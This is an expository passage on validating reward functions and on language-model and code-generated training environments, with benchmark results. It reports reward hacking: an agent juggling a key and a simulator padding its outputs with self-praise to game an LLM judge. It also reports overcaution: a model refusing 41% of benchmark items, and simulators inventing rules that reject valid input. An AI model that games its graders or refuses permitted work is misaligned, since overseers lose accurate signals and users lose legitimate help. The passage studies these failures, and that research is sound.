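A reward function can rank recorded behaviour perfectly and still have a serious fault. Suppose a designer ranks four recordings from the corridor from best to worst. The candidate reward gives 1 for opening the door and 0.5 each time the agent picks up the key.

| Recorded behaviour | Return under the candidate reward |
|---|---|
| Takes the fastest route to the door | 0.88 |
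| Waits for two steps, then takes the same route | 0.72 |
| Fetches the key and stops | 0.41 |
| Never touches the key | 0 |

All six pairs are in the right order, so the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient is 1. But training would lead the agent to juggle the key, which returns 2.13. If the designer added a recording of juggling and ranked it last, the same reward would order four of the ten pairs wrongly, and the coefficient would drop to 0.2.

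More recordings of the same kind would not solve the problem. Muslimani and colleagues found that coefficients from 12 trajectories closely matched those from 1,200 in their grid, but they had deliberately collected varied behaviour from agents partly trained on different rewards. Skalse and colleagues explain that a good result on a test set has limited value here because optimising a reward moves the agent away from the behaviour in the test set, perhaps to behaviour for which the reward is wrong.

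A stored set of trajectories can rule out only faults that show up in those trajectories. A reversed sign will usually put some pairs in the wrong order, and a bonus that depends on an invented field will be zero in every recording, including those where the agent should have earned it. If the person's ranking is right and the comparison uses total return, a misordered pair proves that the reward doesn't match the goal somewhere. Training may still succeed, however. The corridor reward with a single key bonus also misorders some pairs, but the policy that maximizes it opens the door.

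A designer can strengthen the check by deliberately including failures. Recordings of policies that exploited earlier rewards are especially useful, because one failed training run can help test every later candidate. The designer can also write exploits by hand, as *Bird's-Eye View* did with its hopping and rocking robots. Each hand-written sequence of actions has to be run in the environment before anyone can score it, so a designer without a working environment must first predict what those actions would do.

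## How accurately language models predict what an action does

A designer who cannot run the real environment can ask a language model what each action would do. The designer can use the predictions to see how a reward would score new behaviour or to train an agent. Both uses require the model to predict individual transitions correctly and keep track of what has already happened. In most tests, the model predicts a single step from a correct history, which is easier than simulating a whole episode.

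### How a language-model simulator runs

The prompt contains the rules of the environment, its current state or the history of the episode, and the agent's latest action. The model predicts what the agent would observe, such as "The door opens" in the corridor. Depending on the design, it may also predict the change to the state (the door goes from closed to open), the reward (1) and whether the episode ends.

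Real prompts are often much longer. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), by the Qwen Team at the Chinese company Alibaba, includes one for a simulated computer terminal. The prompt describes the task, lists the possible actions, gives the starting state (including the installed software and free disk space) and shows several example steps. It ends by instructing the model to make a particular installation fail because the disk is full.

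When a language model simulates an episode, its output at each step becomes part of its input at the next. A history-based simulator adds the action and the predicted observation to the record of the episode, which the model receives at the next step. In an explicit-state simulator, the model lists what has changed, ordinary code updates a stored state, and the next prompt includes that state. In both designs, mistakes carry over to later steps because the model bases new predictions on its earlier ones as if they were correct.

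The designs differ most when an action has an effect that the agent cannot see immediately. Long, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Traces to Agentic Worlds*, give the example of deleting a file called report.txt. The command may print nothing, but a later attempt to read the file should produce an error. A history-based simulator has to find the deletion in the history and work out its effect, whereas an explicit-state simulator has to record the deletion when it happens.

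A language model simulating an environment can fail in two ways. If the agent picks up a key and the model predicts that the key is still on the floor, the model has got a transition wrong. If it predicts the pickup correctly but six steps later predicts that a door stays locked because the agent has no key, it has lost track of the state. To measure transition errors alone, researchers give the model the true state before each action.

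### Text games and grid worlds

In *Can Language Models Serve as Text-Based World Simulators?*, Wang, Todd and colleagues (2024) ran an early test of how accurately GPT-4 predicts what an action does in a text game. They built a dataset, ByteSized32-State-Prediction, of 76,369 transitions from 31 games about science and common sense, and tested the model on 2,954 of them. GPT-4 received the true state of the game, an action and, in most conditions, the rules. Its accuracy never exceeded 59.9% on transitions that changed something. Wang and colleagues point out that, at that rate, fewer than 1% of ten-step simulations would be correct throughout.

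"Can Language Models Serve as Text-Based World Simulators?" separated the direct effect of an action from what the environment then does by itself. When an agent turns on a tap, for example, the direct effect is that the tap is on, and the environment then fills the cup in the sink. GPT-4 correctly predicted up to 77.1% of direct changes but at most 49.7% of the changes that followed. When it had to predict both together, it tended to leave out the changes that followed. Its errors were concentrated in properties that required arithmetic, common sense or scientific knowledge, such as temperature.

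GPT-4 was better at predicting the reward and whether the game was over. It was right 92.1% of the time when given rules that a language model had written from the game's code, and 61.5% of the time without rules. Four of the researchers tried the transition task themselves, using examples from the five games on which GPT-4 had done worst. They averaged 80%, against 49% for GPT-4. Because of how the games were chosen, these scores are little evidence of the average gap across all the games.

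*Foundation Models as World Models* (Sasso, Conserva and colleagues, 2025) used a much simpler environment, an empty 5-by-5 grid where the agent moves up, down, left or right. It tested all 100 combinations of square and move. Given detailed rules, GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 got every one right. Given only the coordinates of two corners, they still got 96% or 97%, and most errors occurred near the edges. Gemma 2b, the smallest model, got 13% with the detailed rules. GPT-4 did equally well on a 16-by-16 grid.

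The detailed prompt, as printed, wrongly says that coordinates are always lower than n − 1. Squares along the top and right edges have a coordinate of exactly n − 1. GPT-4's perfect score suggests that it relied on what it already knew about grids instead of applying the sentence literally. This helped here, but the same habit would cause errors in an environment with an unusual rule.

The models had more trouble with chance events. Sasso and colleagues asked each model 1,000 times for a random square in which to place the reward, and none came close to choosing all squares equally often. They also asked GPT-4 to answer 1 with a stated probability and 0 otherwise. It answered 1 in 75% of cases when the stated probability was 60%, and in 92% when it was 80%. A simulator with this bias would jam a door only about 25% of the time when it should jam 40% of the time. When the designer knows the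 probabilities, ordinary code can avoid this problem by drawing the random number and passing the result to the model.

### Correct replies and wrong states

Language agents often work with software such as booking systems, where one request can change several records. In *EnvSimBench*, Liu, Hui and colleagues (2026) tested how well seven models simulate the effects of such requests. They had an agent use tools in a large set of small software environments, while a Python program executed each request and recorded the reply and the state before and after. From these records they selected 400 transitions in 167 environments. For each transition, the model received the true starting state, the request and the tool's source code, and had to write the reply and list every change to the state.

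The benchmark scores the reply and the resulting state separately, and each has to match exactly. Every model got the state right at least 99% of the time on the 100 transitions that changed nothing, but accuracy on the 300 that changed something ranged from 10% for DeepSeek-V3.2 to 23% for Qwen3.5-397B. The no-change transitions raise overall state accuracy to between 33% and 42%, and a simulator that always predicted no change would score 25%.

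The table gives the range across the seven models for each number of changes the request made. The second set of results comes from a larger collection that Liu and colleagues generated later, with 100 transitions for each number of changes.

| Changes to the state | Exact state match, 400 transitions | Exact state match, larger set |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99–100% | 98–100% |
| 1 | 36–72% | 53–81% |
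| 2 | 8–28% | 22–39% |
| 3 | 24–36% | 0–30% |
| 4 | 6–30% | 11–19% |
| 5 | 0–4% | 1–6% |
| 6 | 0–8% | 3–9% |
| 7 | 6–50% | 6–24% |

Accuracy drops sharply when an action makes more than one change, but the number of changes only roughly indicates difficulty. For example, blocking out seven days in a calendar makes seven changes that follow one pattern, so a model that recognises the pattern can get them all right. Requests that change several different records are harder because the model has to work out each new value separately.

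One such request checks a one-time password and should change five values in three places. Six of the seven models wrote exactly the right reply, but none predicted all five changes correctly. Liu and colleagues report that when DeepSeek-V3.2, GLM-5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro failed to predict a state with three or more changes, they still wrote a correct reply 50% to 64% of the time. Their more detailed figures imply an even higher share for GLM-5.

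In the corridor, the equivalent is a simulator that replies "You drop the key" but still records the key as being in the agent's hand. The agent sees no sign of an error and can later open the door without fetching the key. A program that assigns the reward by checking the final state would also be checking the wrong state. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and MiniMax-M2.7 made fewer of these hidden errors, mainly because they often wrote replies in the wrong format. Liu and colleagues suggest this could make them safer as simulators, since a monitoring program can catch a badly formatted reply.

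Other errors came from rules the models had made up. In one example, the agent submitted three wildlife observations, and the tool accepted them all. DeepSeek-V3.2 rejected them as duplicates made within a minute of each other, although they were more than 11 days apart. Three other models rejected valid latitudes such as 38.75. The code in the prompt contained no check that these observations would have failed, though much real software does check for duplicates and bad coordinates.

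### How much exact matching explains

Under exact matching, even a tiny discrepancy counts as a complete failure, and some of the values were impossible to predict. In the password example, one of the five values was the time at which the program ran. Qwen3.5 identified all five changes but got the time wrong by 34 seconds, so its answer counted as wrong. Depending on the model, such values appear in 23% to 28% of the failed predictions with three or more changes.

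They account for only a small part of the low scores, however. GPT-5.4 got 48 of the 250 larger updates right, or 19%. Excluding every failure that involved a value of this kind would raise its score to about 25%. Many of those predictions contained other errors, as in the password example, where all the models except Qwen3.5 missed at least one value besides the time.

When the original 400 transitions are grouped by number of changes, some groups also have only four to six transitions, so a single answer could move a group's score by 17 to 25 percentage points. The larger set has the same broad pattern, so the drop is unlikely to be due to chance in sampling.

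A more serious objection is that the main results come from models with step-by-step reasoning switched off, and tracing what a program does seems to require it. When Liu and colleagues repeated the test with reasoning switched on, DeepSeek-V3.2 improved from 10% to 19% on transitions that changed something, but the best score rose only from 23% to 25%.

Training helped more with small updates than with large ones. Liu and colleagues trained a model with 4 billion parameters on 6,230 transitions from other environments. It predicted 45% of states correctly overall, slightly more than any of the seven much larger models. It matched or beat them all at each update size from one to four changes, but with five changes it was right 2% of the time.

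### Keeping track of a long episode

EnvSimBench gives the model the true state, so none of these failures comes from forgetting it. *GlobeBench* (Saban, Bannur et al., 2026) tests newer models without providing the state. The model sees the earlier actions and responses in an episode and must predict the response to the next action. The 1,632 items cover code, business software, games, mathematics and science, and dialogue. A program executed each final action to produce the correct answer. Automatic checks grade the clear cases, and a language model grades the rest.

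GPT-6 Astra scored highest, at 49.6%, about twice the 25.2% of the older GPT-5.5. Grok 4.6 came second with 28.1%. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 26.4%, but it refused 41% of the items, which the benchmark counts as failures. Nearly all the refusals were due to safeguards against cyberattacks. It answered about 45% of the remaining items correctly, but that figure is not directly comparable with the other scores, because the refused items may have been easier or harder than the rest.

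On average, the 20 models tested correctly predicted an action's effect 43% of the time when the action changed nothing, and 5% of the time when it changed something not named in the action. For example, closing a customer's account might also cancel that customer's orders. Every model did worse when the answer depended on an event more than 40 turns earlier.

These two difficulties mostly occur together, so the results do not show how much each contributes. On the 952 items that have both, the best model, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded only 33.5% of the time, and the median for the other 19 models was 2.2%. Astra's score suggests that the task is not beyond language models in general. Patronus AI, which built the benchmark, also makes one of the simulators it tested, but that simulator came 19th.

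Long and colleagues try to reduce forgetting by changing how the simulator works. In their system, Trace2Env, a language model first uses recordings of the real environment to write a reference book of its rules, with examples. During an episode, a second model looks up the relevant parts and proposes both an observation and a list of state changes. Ordinary code checks the changes against the rules before storing them. The system keeps the reference book separate from the state of the current episode, so a file in an old recording does not turn up in a new simulation. The simulator treats anything missing from the stored state as unknown rather than nonexistent.

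Long and colleagues report that single predictions were more accurate with their method than with an ordinary prompt. In two text games, actions that an agent chose in the simulation were also valid more often when the researchers repeated them in the real game. The method's checks on state changes can catch a proposal that breaks a known rule, but they could miss one that follows the rules but omits a side effect.

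### Training a simulator on recorded episodes

When many recorded episodes are available, a designer can also train the simulator on them. In *From Word to World*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, to predict the next observation in five text environments: ALFWorld (household chores), SciWorld (school science experiments), TextWorld (adventure games), WebShop (online shopping) and StableToolBench (single calls to web tools). GPT-4o, acting as the agent, produced 40,000 recorded episodes in each of the first three environments and 70,000 in WebShop.

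A prediction counts as correct if both the observation and the reward exactly match the real ones. The table compares the fine-tuned Qwen model with the best of seven larger models that were given three examples in the prompt but were not fine-tuned. The Llama results are similar.

| Environment | Best prompted model | Fine-tuned Qwen | Consistency ratio with Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 77% | 99.9% | 0.96 |
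| SciWorld | 73% | 98.6% | 0.91 |
| TextWorld | 49% | 70.6% | 0.92 |
| WebShop | 66% | 79.1% | 0.67 |
| StableToolBench | 0% | 48.9% | not measured |

The near-perfect results come from environments with fixed rules, and in ALFWorld and SciWorld the simulator also received a full description of the starting state. Agents succeeded about as often in the simulated ALFWorld as in the real one, even with new layouts and new types of room, so the simulator had not simply memorised the rooms in its training data. Accuracy in the three rule-based environments levelled off after about 20,000 episodes. That is still a lot of data to collect by running the real environment, so the method is most useful where recordings already exist or where the real environment is too slow for training.

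These accuracy figures, like those from the other benchmarks, assume a correct history. The consistency ratio in the last column measures what happens when the simulator has to build on its own predictions:

1. An agent attempts a set of tasks inside the simulator, and the researchers record its actions.
2. They replay the same actions in the real environment and count how often the task succeeds.
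3. They divide this success rate by the agent's success rate when it works in the real environment from the start.

consistency ratio = success of replayed actions ÷ success in the real environment

GPT-4o succeeded in 29.4% of tasks in the real WebShop. The actions it chose in the simulated shop succeeded in 16.5% of cases when replayed in the real one, a ratio of 0.56.

Accuracy on single steps is an incomplete guide to the consistency ratio. The simulator matched fewer individual observations in TextWorld than in WebShop, but its consistency ratio was much higher in TextWorld. TextWorld can describe the same situation in several ways, so many of the mismatches are harmless differences in wording. In WebShop, the simulator has to predict which products a search will return, and an agent that selects an invented product cannot buy it in the real shop. When Li and colleagues began the simulation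 with real search results, GPT-4o's consistency ratio rose from 0.56 to almost 1.

In TextWorld, GPT-4o-mini succeeded in every simulated episode, but only 69% of those episodes succeeded when replayed. The ratio of 0.71 indicates a problem but does not show that the simulator reported false successes. The ratio can also exceed 1. GPT-4.1 had a ratio of 1.04 in ALFWorld because its simulated plans worked slightly more often than its real attempts. Since the ratio compares only overall success rates, it can be close to 1 even if the agent succeeded on different tasks.

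The ratios vary widely between agents. For the Qwen simulator in WebShop, the ratio was 0.82 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.16 with GPT-4o-mini. The 0.16 is uncertain because GPT-4o-mini succeeded in only 6% of real tasks. The 0.67 in the table is one average success rate divided by another, which gives successful agents more weight. A plain average of the seven agents' ratios would be 0.59.

Li and colleagues attribute the lower ratios of weak agents to the training data. All the episodes came from GPT-4o, and weaker agents take actions that GPT-4o would seldom take. In SciWorld, the researchers trained one simulator on 4,000 episodes from GPT-4o and another on 1,000 episodes from each of four agents. GPT-4o-mini, which was not one of the four, had a ratio of 0.49 with the first simulator and 0.81 with the second. But the ratio for Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 0.87 to 0.75, even though it was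 one of the four. An agent that has just started training also behaves unlike an expert, so a simulator trained only on expert episodes may be least accurate when the agent begins to learn from it.

### Qwen-AgentWorld

In *From Word to World*, Li and colleagues also trained single simulators on up to five text environments. The Qwen Team trained one for seven kinds of environment: software tools, web search, computer terminals, programming projects, Android phones, websites and desktop computers. It represents screens as text. The team trained two versions, with 35 billion and 397 billion parameters, in three stages using more than 10 million recorded episodes.

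In the first stage, the model learned to predict the text of real observations and also trained on specialist material in subjects such as law, medicine and finance. Responses that only repeat the request contain little information about the environment, so the Qwen Team largely excluded them from the training signal. The second stage used 7,094 examples to teach the model to reason about an action before predicting its result. The third stage trained the model by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for accurate predictions.

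Most of that reward came from a language-model judge, which graded each prediction from 1 to 5 for format, factual accuracy, consistency, realism and quality. The simulator learned to exploit the judge by adding self-praise to its predictions, such as a remark that an operation had finished with every field filled in correctly. The Qwen Team narrowed the judge's criteria, had it grade only the predicted observation, and based a tenth of the reward on programs that check for correct answers.

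To evaluate the result, the team built AgentWorldBench, which contains 2,170 steps from recorded episodes of strong agents. GPT-5.2 grades each prediction against the real observation on the same five criteria, and the grades are averaged into a score out of 100. The 397-billion-parameter version scored 58.71, compared with 58.25 for GPT-5.4 and 54.74 for the Qwen model it was trained from. The smaller version rose from 47.73 to 56.39. Web search was the hardest category, with a best score of 37.82, probably because, as in WebShop, the simulator has no way to determine what a real search would return.

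The judge is more lenient than EnvSimBench about unpredictable details. The contents of a file have to match exactly, but a timestamp only needs the right format and a plausible value. This is sensible, but it makes the score depend on how the judge rates plausibility. The three judges the Qwen Team tried ranked the models in nearly the same order, which supports the broad ranking more than a half-point lead over GPT-5.4.

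Even when judges agree, a simulator trained on the same five criteria they use still has an advantage. It could improve its grades by learning what judges like, as the self-praise showed, without predicting the environment any better. The Qwen Team reports that separate checks by programs supported the main findings, so learning what judges like is unlikely to explain the whole improvement.

The smaller version compared less well with other models on GlobeBench. It scored 14.5%, came 15th out of 20, and was below the median of the general-purpose models on 14 of the 19 skills tested. Many of those models are newer than the ones in the Qwen Team's comparison, which explains part of the difference. The scoring also differs, because GlobeBench fails a prediction that contains a wrong value, while the AgentWorldBench judge can still give it good grades for format and realism. A score of 56 on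 AgentWorldBench therefore does not mean that 56% of the predictions were correct.

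## Environments that language models write as code

Instead of predicting each step, a language model can write the rules once as a code environment, which an ordinary computer then runs. For the corridor, the door rule might read:

```
if action == "open" and cell == 4 and has_key:
    door_open = True
    reward = 1
```

An environment written as code gives the same result every time it receives the same state and action. If it uses random numbers, fixing the seed makes its results repeatable. Only code can change a stored value such as `has_key`, so an agent that picks up a key on step 3 still has it on step 60 unless a rule removes it. A person can read the rules or run them on any state. Dainese, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024) found in *Generating Code World Models with Large Language Models* that generated programs produced transitions 10,000 to a million times faster than a language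 model queried at each step.

Mistakes in an environment's code are repeatable too. An error in the success check, the code that decides whether the agent has completed its task, makes the reward wrong every time it affects the result.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* that the advantages of code apply where the environment follows precise rules. Their chart of published systems lists none that use executable code to model social behaviour, such as a customer's replies.

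### Fitting code to recorded transitions

Recordings of the real environment, if they exist, can serve as tests for the code. In GIF-MCTS, a method by Dainese and colleagues, a language model writes a Python function from a text description of the environment. The function takes a state and an action and returns the next state, the reward and whether the episode is over. For most environments, the test data are ten recorded episodes of at most 100 steps, five of random actions and five of mediocre play.

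The first three letters of the name stand for the three ways in which the system produces a new program:

- **Generate:** the model keeps the opening lines of an earlier program and writes the rest again.
- **Improve:** the model receives a whole program, one transition that the program got wrong and the correct answer.
- **Fix:** the model receives a program that crashed, along with the error message, and has up to three attempts to repair it.

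The other letters stand for Monte Carlo tree search, which the system uses to allocate a limited number of attempts. The search favours programs that have led to good results but still tries neglected ones. After each attempt, the system runs the new program on every recorded transition. The program earns a third of a point for each of the next state, reward and end-of-episode signal it predicts correctly, and its accuracy is its average score per transition. The search stops when a program predicts every transition correctly or the attempts run out, and returns the most accurate program.

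WorldCoder, which Tang and colleagues developed at about the same time, follows the same cycle of writing, running and repairing. It always revises a complete program, which it picks at random, favouring programs with more correct predictions. When Dainese and colleagues re-implemented it with the same number of model calls as GIF-MCTS, it did somewhat worse, perhaps because its programs were less varied.

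They tested the generated programs on 18 standard environments by giving each program to a planner, an algorithm that tries out actions inside the program before choosing one in the real environment. The planning score is 0 for random actions and 1 for the same planner using the real environment as its model. With GPT-4 Turbo, programs for environments with a fixed list of actions averaged 0.91 for accuracy and 0.81 for planning. For continuous control, which includes simulated humanoids, the averages were 0.40 and 0.26. These results are from 2024 and newer models write better code, but coding a body's physics from scratch is much harder than coding the rules of a grid.

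Planning scores were lower than accuracy largely because the programs mispredicted how episodes end. Successful endings are rare in the recordings but essential to a planner. Suppose the corridor recordings contain 1,000 transitions and the door opens in five of them. A program with no rule for opening the door would be 99.5% accurate, but a planner using it would never find a reward. In a simplified version of Read to Fight Monsters, a grid game with a written manual, the planning score was 0.31 with a program that had 0.71 accuracy, and it reached 1.00 only with a program that matched every transition.

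Matching every transition doesn't guarantee a correct program, because the system measures accuracy on the same recordings it uses to revise the program. If no recording shows an agent trying to open the door without the key, a program that requires the key and one that doesn't will both score 100%. The method also assumes that the environment is deterministic and that the agent can observe all of it. When outcomes are random, a single recorded outcome can't show whether the program has the right probabilities.

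### Inventing an environment from a description

Agent World Model (AWM), which Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Infinity Synthetic Environments for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, describe, needs no recordings because its environments are new. It starts from 100 popular domain names and uses GPT-5 throughout:

1. The model writes descriptions of 1,000 services, such as an online shop. A filter favours services whose users create and change records.
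2. For each service, it writes ten tasks that a user might want done.
3. It designs a database that can support those tasks and fills it with sample records.
4. It specifies the tools an agent can call, then writes the Python code behind them. An average environment has 35 tools and about 2,000 lines of code.
5. For each task, it writes a verifier, which compares the database before and after the agent's attempt.

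The system runs each piece of code and sends any error back to the model, up to five times. To save money, Wang and colleagues allowed up to 10% of the results to contain errors at each stage. The whole process cost about $57 per hundred environments.

Code that runs can still contain bugs. GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each reviewed 100 of the environments and found bugs in 74% and 83% of them, respectively. Many of the bugs affected only unusual inputs. GPT-5.1 judged that bugs blocked 14.0% of tasks, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged that they blocked 11.5%. Environments from a rival system, EnvScaler, had fewer bugs each, but those bugs blocked about half of the tasks, so the number of bugs does not reliably indicate how usable an environment is.

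Wang and colleagues had GPT-5 assess each attempt because they did not trust the generated verifiers to set the reward alone. GPT-5 reads the transcript and the verifier's findings, then decides whether the agent completed the task, partly completed it, made an error or ran into a faulty environment. They trained a model with 8 billion parameters on 526 of the environments and tested it on BFCLv3, a benchmark of tool use. The model scored 65.9 when GPT-5 used both the transcript and the verifier's findings, 60.0 when the verifiers set the reward alone, and 55.5 when GPT-5 used only the transcript. Before this training, it scored 53.8.

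They also trained agents on the same tasks and tools with GPT-5 simulating the responses. The agents trained in the code environments had higher overall scores on all three benchmarks and at all three model sizes, though some differences were small. This supports using code, but the simulated version presumably had no real database for a verifier to inspect, so better rewards may explain part of the gain.

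During training, the agents never solved 24% to 28% of the tasks, depending on model size. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that the tasks are challenging, but some may be impossible, and training results alone are not enough to tell hard tasks from impossible ones.

### Checking that a task can be done

Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds*, separate impossible tasks from hard ones by searching for a solution. They had a language model generate 500 websites, including shops, banks and health services, with 6,842 tasks. A program starts from each task's initial state and tries every available action, then every action from each resulting state, until it reaches a state that passes the task's success check or hits a step limit. It found a solution for 48.6% of the tasks. Some of the others may have had longer solutions, but an agent with a similar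 limit could not have completed those either.

One task was to buy a wireless mouse for under $30. Each page looked plausible, but the site had four faults:

- the route to the shopping cart was broken;
- the mouse cost $24.99 in the product list and $34.99 on its own page;
- the "Add to cart" button changed the page without adding anything to the cart in the database;
- the success check looked for an order marked "placed", but no button could place one.

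No agent could have completed this task. The repair restored the route, made every page use the database price, and connected the cart and a new order button to the database.

The repair process combines ordinary programs, which look for faults such as broken links and invalid data, with four GPT-4 reviewers. The reviewers check page structure, content, consistency between pages, and whether each task can be completed. A fault found by one reviewer can trigger another check. For example, if a page is missing, the system rechecks the tasks that need it. The system repairs faults in order of their severity and how much else depends on them, then rechecks the surrounding pages. This process raised the share of tasks with a solution to 94.8%, compared with 53.2% for the ordinary programs alone, and took an average of 18 minutes per website.

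The repair process used its own search to decide when to stop, so Zhang and colleagues checked the result with a separately written search program. That program found solutions for 92.9% of a sample of tasks. The researchers also replayed a smaller sample themselves and judged 91.7% of it workable. Both results are close enough to the original figure to make it credible.

They then trained a small neural network, with fewer than 10 million parameters, and tested it on three existing benchmarks. The table shows success rates with a reward for completing the task (middle column) and with added rewards for progress (last column).

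| Benchmark | Raw websites | Verified websites, completion reward | Verified websites, progress rewards added |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena (180 tasks) | 12.4% | 14.7% | 18.6% |
| WebShop | 29.6% | 37.2% | 43.8% |
| MiniWoB++ | 38.9% | 48.5% | 55.4% |

If the agents on raw websites also received only the completion reward, verification accounts for more than half of the total gain on WebShop and MiniWoB++. It accounts for a smaller share on WebArena, where the intervals around 12.4% and 14.7% overlap, so the benefit of verification alone is uncertain. The progress reward is the change in the fraction of a task's conditions that the agent has met, so an agent that undoes a step loses the credit for it, much as in potential-based shaping.

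Impossible tasks seem to do the most damage. Without the reviewer that checks whether tasks can be completed, only 75.6% of tasks had a solution, and the trained agent's success rate on unseen generated websites fell from 58.7% to 38.5%. Zhang and colleagues also planted individual faults in repaired websites, and success rates fell most when buttons were missing or success checks were impossible to satisfy. Faulty content was more common in the raw websites but usually did less harm.

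These websites combine code with a language model, which proposes lasting changes to the database during training, such as adding an order. A program rejects any proposal that alters fields the action should not touch or breaks the database's rules. Without this filter, the share of updates that left the database in an invalid state rose from 2.8% to 14.3%. The program could still accept a wrong value that breaks no rule.

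The search for a solution would also count a task as feasible if its success check always returned true, because it applies the check to the starting state before trying any action. Finding a solution shows that the check can accept something, but a useful check also has to reject failed attempts.

### Three tests for a success check

*RoMA* (Hu, Diao and colleagues, 2026) requires its coding agent to test for both kinds of mistake. The agent, GPT-6 Astra, wrote 5,000 tasks for simulated robot arms. An existing simulator, SAPIEN, provides the physics, so the language model supplies only the scene, the instructions and the success check. The check helps decide whether to accept the environment, selects successful attempts for the robot's model to imitate, and provides the reward in reinforcement learning. A fault in it would therefore affect every stage of training.

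For each task, the agent also writes code that constructs a solved state and, usually, some near misses, or counterexamples. The check must accept the solved state and reject both the starting state and every near miss.

The corridor can show how this works if the episode continues after the door opens. Suppose the new task is to open the door, then put the key back on the floor of cell 0. The model writes this check:

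```
def check(state):
    return state.door_open and state.key_cell == 0
```

The planted bug is that `key_cell` gives the key's location even while the agent is carrying it. The table shows the result for four constructed states.

| State | Correct answer | Answer from the check |
|---|---|---|
| Start: door closed, key on the floor of cell 0 | Reject | Reject |
| Goal: door open, key on the floor of cell 0 | Accept | Accept |
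| Counterexample: door open, key on the floor of cell 4 | Reject | Reject |
| Counterexample: door open, agent in cell 0 holding the key | Reject | Accept |

The last row exposes the bug, and adding `and not state.has_key` fixes it. Without that row, the faulty check would have passed all three tests, and an agent trained on it would have no incentive to put the key down.

In Hu and colleagues' system, 12.9% of test reports flagged a faulty check, and the coding agent revised 20.1% of the environments after such a report. At acceptance, 99.9% of environments met all three conditions. However, 13.9% had no counterexamples and so met the third condition automatically, and the median environment had only two. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the tests catch major bugs but do not prove that a check is complete.

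*Envs-FORGE*, a 2026 paper by Wu, Yang and colleagues, uses a different check for tasks that an agent performs by typing commands into a computer terminal. The language model writes the instructions, files, tests and a reference solution together. The system then runs the reference solution and accepts the environment only if the solution earns the full reward. This checks that the task can be solved within the environment's rules, which RoMA's three tests do not check because RoMA constructs the solved state directly. But the check would not detect a test that rewards everything.

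Wu and colleagues needed 291 attempts to obtain 100 accepted environments. A 35-billion-parameter model trained on them improved from 40.0% to 49.2% on one set of terminal tasks. The comparison environments, which came from other prompting methods, had passed the same acceptance test, so the experiment does not measure how much the test helped.

### Faults that pass every test

An environment can pass both RoMA's and Envs-FORGE's tests and still reward the wrong behaviour. Suppose the corridor has the corrected success check, but its door rule omits `and has_key`. The check gives the right answer for all four constructed states, because checking them doesn't run the door rule. A reference solution that fetches the key, opens the door, and returns the key also earns the full reward, in 13 actions.

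An agent can also move right twice and open the door without touching the key. The check accepts this result because the door is open and the key is still on the floor of cell 0. With γ = 0.9, the shortcut returns 0.81 and the intended route 0.28, so training favours the shortcut. A search like Zhang and colleagues' would find the three-action solution first, but it would record only that the task was possible. A person who read the solution would notice the problem, and automated attempts to fool the check (fuzzing) might also find it.

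More tests of the same kind may not help if the model has misunderstood the task. Suppose a shop accepts returns within 30 days of delivery, but the model assumes that the 30 days start at purchase. It writes a task in which a customer asks to return an item bought 35 days ago and delivered 28 days ago. The reference solution wrongly declines the request, and it passes because the success check looks for a request marked "declined".

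The check rejects the starting state because the request is still open. It accepts the solved state and rejects a counterexample in which the agent issues a refund. The reference solution earns the full reward. All parts of the environment are consistent with one another, but the agent learns to deny refunds to customers who are entitled to them.

This can happen because the same model writes the task, the solution and the tests. Wu and colleagues accurately describe their acceptance test as certifying "internal task consistency". A second language model might make the same assumption about returns, so its approval would be only limited evidence that the task is correct. A person who knows the shop's policy, or a record of how the shop handled a similar request, could expose the mistake. The recorded transitions in GIF-MCTS can expose mistakes in the same way because they come from the real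 environment.

Consistency tests also cannot reveal situations that the language model left out of the environment. AWM has no tasks in which the agent should refuse to act, and its reward for correctly formatted tool calls discourages refusals. After training, the 8-billion-parameter model's score on BFCLv3's hallucination tests fell from 76.4 to 70.8, although the scores of the smaller and larger models changed little. Wang and colleagues suggest that the format reward caused the drop, which could have happened even in an environment without bugs.

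Success outside the generated environments is some evidence that they are realistic. As Hu and colleagues increased the number of training environments from 100 to 5,000, their robot model's success rate in a different simulator rose from 11% to 56%. The final model also succeeded in 23 of 30 trials on a real robot arm, without any training data from real robots. But RoMA takes its physics from an established simulator and its movable objects from scans of real ones, so these results are weaker evidence that environments such as AWM's are realistic, where the language model also writes the rules.

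## How reward and transition errors become policy errors

An imperfect environment can still train a good policy. The simulation lemma, which *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) credits to Kearns and Singh, is the standard result on how much an environment's errors matter. It uses the largest errors in a simulator's rewards and transitions to bound the error in the simulator's estimate of a policy's value. The lemma applies whether a language model predicts each step or has written the whole environment as code.

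### The simulation lemma, step by step

Let ε be the largest error in any simulated reward, and δ the largest error in any simulated transition. The lemma measures transition errors by L1 distance, which is the sum of the absolute differences between the real and simulated probabilities of each possible next state. If a simulator shifts a probability of 0.01 from one next state to another, two probabilities are each off by 0.01, so the distance is 0.02.

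Rewards lie between 0 and Rmax. The value of a state under a policy is the expected discounted return from that state onwards, which is at most Rmax ÷ (1 − γ). Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, print a short proof, which runs as follows:

1. In reality and in the simulator alike, the value of a state is the reward for the next step plus γ times the average value of the next state.
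2. The simulator's error about a state's value therefore has two parts: an error in the reward, which is at most ε, and γ times the error in the average value of the next state.
3. The average can be wrong because the simulator sends the agent to the wrong states. At worst it moves δ ÷ 2 of the probability from a state worth Rmax ÷ (1 − γ) to a state worth nothing, an error of δRmax ÷ (2(1 − γ)). The average can also be wrong because the simulator misjudges the states themselves, by at most D, the largest value error anywhere.
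4. These limits hold for every state, including the one with the largest error, so D ≤ ε + γδRmax ÷ (2(1 − γ)) + γD.

Moving γD to the left and dividing by 1 − γ gives the lemma:

D ≤ ε ÷ (1 − γ) + γδRmax ÷ (2(1 − γ)²)

This bound applies to a single policy run in both the simulator and the real environment. Training also chooses a policy, the one with the highest value in the simulator. The simulated value may be up to D too low for the truly best policy and up to D too high for the chosen one, so the chosen policy's real value is at most 2D below the best.

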